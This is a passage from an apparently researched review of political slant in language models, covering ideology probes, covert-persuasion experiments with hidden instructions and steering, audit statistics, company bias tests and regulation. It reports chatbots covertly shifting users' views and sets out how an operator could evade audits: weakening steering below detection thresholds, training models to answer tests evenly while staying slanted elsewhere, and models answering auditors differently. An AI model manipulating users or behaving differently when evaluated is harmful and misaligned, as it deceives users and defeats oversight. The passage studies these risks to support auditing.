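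In a student project at Brown University, Nourji looked for a shared scale inside the models by training probes on 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. The members' left-right scores were estimated from their votes with the NOMINATE method. The best attention heads reached correlations of 0.42 in Llama 2, 0.67 in Llama 3.1 and 0.46 in Qwen 2.5. For members of Congress in roughly the same years, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.87, so the age of the data isn't the main reason for the gap. The models' training data may contain less about individual European politicians.

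The heads that best predicted ideology in Congress were mostly the same ones that best predicted it in the European Parliament. Nourji found a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings of heads, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either of them and the ranking from the letter-reversal control. This suggests that the models process American and European ideology in similar places. But the two political prompts were nearly identical and both ended with "said that", while the letter-reversal prompt had a different form. Some heads may be good at retrieving any fact about a person at that point in a sentence. A better control would use the same political prompt to predict something unrelated, such as each politician's age.

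Attention heads that encode both American and European ideology could use a different direction for each. If the two directions were at right angles, steering along one would have little effect on the other. Researchers could test this by applying the probe trained on Congress to European politicians without retraining it, and then steering with both directions. Even if the directions matched, they would cover only part of European politics. The second dimension of voting in the European Parliament separates supporters of European integration from its opponents, an issue members of Congress don't vote on.

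## Covert persuasion and how it could be detected

Persuasion by a language model is covert when someone other than the user has given the model a slant and the user doesn't know about it. A company that runs a chatbot could add the slant with a hidden instruction, a steering vector or fine-tuning. The text need not contain anything false, although steering tests have produced invented quotations and slanted "neutral" rewrites. Slanted text isn't covert persuasion when the user has asked for the slant, for example by requesting the conservative case against a tax.

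Ideology scales can help detect covert persuasion only if they measure something that affects people. A model that scores near the centre may influence its users much more than one that scores as very conservative.

### An experiment with hidden instructions

Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, software randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions.

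| Condition | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| Conservative, instructed | Chatted with a model that had scored as conservative on the topic and had a hidden instruction to argue that side |
| Conservative, natural | Chatted with such a model, which had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally |
| Liberal, instructed | The same as the first, with a liberal-scoring model arguing the liberal side |
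| Liberal, natural | The same as the second, with a liberal-scoring model |
| Balanced | Chatted with a model that had an instruction to present both sides |
| Control | Had no chat |

Participants chatted for three minutes, then supported or opposed the proposal. They could see whether there was a chat box, but not which model they were chatting with or what its instructions were.

Models instructed to argue for one side moved participants towards that side by 10.6 percentage points more than models behaving naturally did. The natural models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), nor did the balanced model. Averaged over the instructed and natural models, the effect was 3.5 points. The instructions worked for both sides, but more strongly for the conservative one. Participants moved less when the model argued against their own party, whereas a pilot study had suggested the opposite.

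Aldahoul and colleagues compare the 3.5 points with studies of campaign advertising, in which the average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The comparison probably overstates the chatbots' advantage, because many people have firmer views about candidates than about a particular policy proposal. The experiment also measured opinions straight after the chat, and such effects often fade within days or weeks.

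### What the result means for ideology scales

The experiment doesn't show that a model's measured position mattered, although the paper describes the 3.5 points as a shift towards that position. The instructed models always argued for the side on which they had already scored, so the instruction alone could explain the whole effect. Without the instruction, talking to a conservative-scoring rather than a liberal-scoring model made no detectable difference. Telling some conservative-scoring models to argue the liberal side would show whether the score contributes anything.

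One explanation for the null result is that the models didn't express their measured positions in the chats. The scores came from one-word survey answers, and models mostly sound neutral when they answer real users' political questions. The other explanation is that they did express those positions and nobody was persuaded. Rating the transcripts for political slant would help show which is right.

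Aldahoul and colleagues report that 60% of the instructed conversations ended on the advocated side, compared with 50% of the natural ones, and treat this as a check that the models followed their instructions. But this gap is almost the same size as the main effect, so the figures probably count participants' final answers. If so, they are the main result in another form and aren't independent evidence of what the models wrote.

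The experiment is therefore evidence against using a questionnaire score to predict a model's influence in ordinary conversation. It is much weaker evidence against scales in general, since a score based on the conversation itself might predict influence well. The experiment also varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a user doesn't see. A steering vector might persuade less, because strong steering tends to make text contradictory. A fine-tuned model might persuade as well as one given a system prompt, or better, if it argues its side fluently. Repeating the experiment with all three methods, matched for how slanted their text is, would show whether they differ in persuasiveness.

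### When models have no instruction to persuade

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that models could sway voters without being told to. The researchers recruited 935 registered voters before the 2024 presidential election. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. All participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the task.

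Among people who chatted with a model, Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Relative to the writing group, the gain was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The paper also reports a more striking increase in Biden's lead among these voters, from 0.7% to 4.6%, but it counts anyone who gives a candidate more than 50 points as that candidate's voter. An undecided person who moves from 50 to 51 therefore adds a whole vote to the lead.

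This finding is compatible with the null result of Aldahoul and colleagues, whose confidence interval still allows for the natural models shifting an undecided person by up to about 2 points. Potter and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure, since a 100-point scale can pick up small changes that a choice between support and opposition would miss. But their control group didn't talk to a model, so the shift could come from talking to any well-informed chatbot. Comparing the three models with a balanced one would show how much the slant contributed.

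*Hidden Persuaders* also provides some direct evidence on whether measured slant predicts influence. Claude 3 Opus rated how far the models' side of each conversation favoured Biden or Trump. Among voters who began at exactly 50, those who saw more pro-Biden text moved further towards Biden. The relationship was not significant among supporters of either candidate. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, had the largest effect on neutral voters but the smallest on Trump supporters, some of whom complained about its obvious slant.

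A measured slant may predict influence mainly on people who haven't made up their minds. Even that is uncertain, because the slant varied partly with what the voter said. A voter who was already warming to Biden may have drawn more favourable text from the model, which would produce the same correlation even if the model persuaded no one. Randomly assigning voters to different strengths of steering would remove this problem.

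### Experiments with a deliberate, undisclosed slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text before each message. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after asking the model about them. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

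Participants' budgets moved in the direction of the model's slant, even when it went against their party. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Opinions on the obscure topics also tended to follow the slant, though not in every group. For example, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one on liberal-supported topics, because the neutral model also moved people in that direction.

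Fisher and colleagues tested the three versions on the Political Compass, and the liberal and conservative ones leaned as intended. The neutral version scored as centrist, but it refused to take a side on 76% of the questions. The team also gave the slanted models separate instructions for particular topics, so the Compass scores confirm that the manipulation worked in general but can't be used to predict whether a model will change someone's mind about a specific topic such as covenant marriage.

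The slanted models' responses appealed to values and authority about as often as the neutral model's. They differed mainly in framing, with more emphasis on safety in the conservative model's responses and on fairness in the liberal model's. An audit that looks only for manipulative rhetoric could therefore miss a slant that changes people's decisions.

Writing assistants can have a similar influence without arguing with anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggested sentences from a version of GPT-3 with a hidden instruction to argue one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.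 The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

When a participant argued strongly against the assistant's intended view, its suggestions began to support the participant's view instead, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. With this addition, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view, compared with only 62% of its completions of sentences the participant had started. They also tried fine-tuning the model, but it didn't express the intended view consistently. A slant that looks strong on a questionnaire may therefore be weaker when a user pushes back, so an audit should include users who disagree with the model.

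In 2026, several of the same researchers published a larger follow-up that covered more political topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the study's two experiments had over 2,500 participants. People who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so it can't come only from people adjusting their opinions to match text they had accepted.

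### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most people didn't notice the slant in the writing assistants. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant's slant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. In the follow-up, about three-quarters of participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the participants who used a slanted model said it was biased. To interpret this figure, we'd need to know how many participants said the same of the neutral model. If 40% did, few people could tell the difference. Those who recognised the slant seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected in a few of the tests.

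Warnings were no more effective in the follow-up on writing assistants. Some participants were told before or after writing that the AI was biased, but their attitudes still shifted. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. A more specific warning might work better. For example, telling people that the assistant is instructed to argue against the death penalty would let them discount its arguments on that subject and look for others.

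These results are also a problem for audits that rely on users' impressions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. Hall suggests that companies could measure and adjust for these perceptions, which makes sense if the goal is to build models people trust. But someone who wants to hide a slant could use the same ratings to find the version in which people are least likely to notice it.

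### How many answers an outside audit needs

An outside auditor usually can't see a chatbot's instructions or activations, and has to infer a slant from its answers. Suppose the auditor asks political questions of both the suspect chatbot and a reference, such as the same model without the operator's instructions, and classifies each answer as favouring the left or the right. If the reference is near 50% and the true difference between the two is d, the number of answers needed from each is about

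n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / d² = 3.92 / d²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.25 is the variance of a two-option answer when both options are equally likely. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of answers required.

| Audit | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 60% against 50% | About 390 answers from each |
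| 53.5% against 50% | About 3,200 answers from each |
| 53.5% against 50%, separately for 20 topics | About 6,100 answers from each per topic |
| 53.5% against 50%, asking each question ten times | About 17,600 answers from each |
| 53.5% against 50%, same questions for both, 10% of answers differ | About 640 questions |

The third row uses a stricter threshold because an auditor who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm. The fourth row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers, or 5.5 times as many in this case. An auditor can easily generate thousands of answers, but they aren't independent if they come from repeating the same few questions.

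The last row shows how much the auditor gains by putting the same questions to both versions. Most pairs of answers then match, and only the ones that differ carry information. This requires a good reference, which is easy to get if the operator uses an open model but may be impossible to get if it uses a private one. Without a reference, the auditor could test whether the answers differ from an even split, but 50% is not necessarily neutral.

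Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*, used outside baselines instead. Before the 2024 European and US elections, their automated users asked four search engines and two chatbots neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for". They counted how often the answers mentioned each political group, then compared the counts for Google and ChatGPT with past election results, polls and news coverage. In Europe, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than any other political family.

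Counting mentions doesn't measure endorsement, because an answer that warns readers about a far-right party adds to that party's total. The audit also included only 205 chatbot answers, compared with about 4,360 pages of search results. If an auditor split 205 answers evenly between two chatbots, the smallest difference they could reliably detect on a left-or-right measure would be about 20 points, so an audit of this size would probably miss a slant of 10 points.

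Even a large audit could miss a slant that isn't always there. An operator could add a steering vector only for users in one state, only on immigration, or only in the week before an election. Models also adapt to who seems to be asking, so an auditor who sounds like a researcher may get different answers than an ordinary voter would. Auditors should use varied and realistic accounts, and repeat the test at times the operator can't predict.

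### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

AI companies publish their own political tests, which check whether a model treats different sides fairly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias, by looking for five faults:

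- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue more than the other
- declining to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than earlier ones. The score doesn't show the direction of bias, so a left-leaning model and a right-leaning one could both score 0.1. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most of those responses are presumably not about politics. If only 1% of all responses were political, up to 1% of the political ones could show bias under this estimate.

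Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either is a refusal.

| Model | Even-handedness |
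|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned these scores. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. They differed most on Llama 4's score. But agreement between models can come from shared blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

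Neither company's test places a model on a scale with voters or legislators. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still answer most survey questions as a strong Democrat would. A model with centrist survey answers could also write much better essays for one side. Fairness may well be the better goal for a general-purpose assistant, but these scores can't be used to measure how far, or in which direction, a hidden slant has moved a model.

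The tests also examine the companies' own configurations. Anthropic ran Claude with the system prompt it uses on its own website, and notes that businesses building on Claude don't have to follow the same standards of even-handedness. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a voter-information service running Claude with a hidden instruction is even-handed. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to such businesses, and the company tests compliance with its election rules on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them. But this test measures how the model responds to requests for things such as election misinformation. The model might not treat a mild instruction to favour one side of a tax debate as harmful.

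Both companies could learn more by running their tests on models with a known slant. If Anthropic steered Claude to the right by increasing amounts and the even-handedness score barely changed, auditors would know not to rely on that score to find hidden steering.

### The dual-use problem

Auditors could use a validated scale to measure how far a chatbot has moved and which politicians or voters it now resembles, but so could an operator. An operator who knew that auditors collect 390 answers per group could weaken a steering vector until the shift was only 3.5 points, which such an audit would catch about one time in six.

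An operator could also use measured slant to choose a different model for each audience. Potter and colleagues calculated the effect of having Biden supporters and neutral voters talk to Llama 3, and Trump supporters talk to GPT-4, the least pro-Biden of the three models. Biden's margin would go from −0.4% to 6.8%, a much bigger change than in the full experiment. They chose this combination after seeing the results, so the figure is probably too high, but it shows how slant scores could help with targeting. In the same paper, they reduced the left lean of two Llama models by editing the models' internal representations, and a similar edit in the opposite direction could increase it.

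On the other hand, persuasion doesn't require a good scale. The hidden instructions in these experiments were a few sentences long and worked without anyone calibrating them against legislators or voters. An operator can also run its own experiments on users and keep whichever version changes the most minds. Outside auditors can't run such experiments without the operator's cooperation, so they have more to gain than the operator does from a published scale.

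The case for publishing the methods therefore seems stronger, as long as auditors keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise, an operator could train a model to give balanced answers to the test and slanted ones everywhere else. Other researchers can't check questions they haven't seen, but auditors could let them do so later by releasing each set once it is no longer in use.

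### Rules on hidden slant

In the United States, political pressure has mostly concerned left-wing slant. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". An executive order from July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

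The order thus treats disclosure as a remedy for slant. Vendors can meet the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. Disclosing the system prompt would have exposed the slant in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, but it wouldn't reveal a steering vector or the effects of fine-tuning. The order also applies to what the government buys, not to the chatbots most voters use.

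The European Union's AI Act is broader in that it covers systems sold to the public. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to argue one side could count as a deceptive technique, but it is less clear that a changed opinion about a tax proposal counts as significant harm. A score on an ideology scale would be weak evidence in such a case. A regulator would need something closer to a randomised experiment showing that people who used the slanted system made different decisions from people who used it without the slant.
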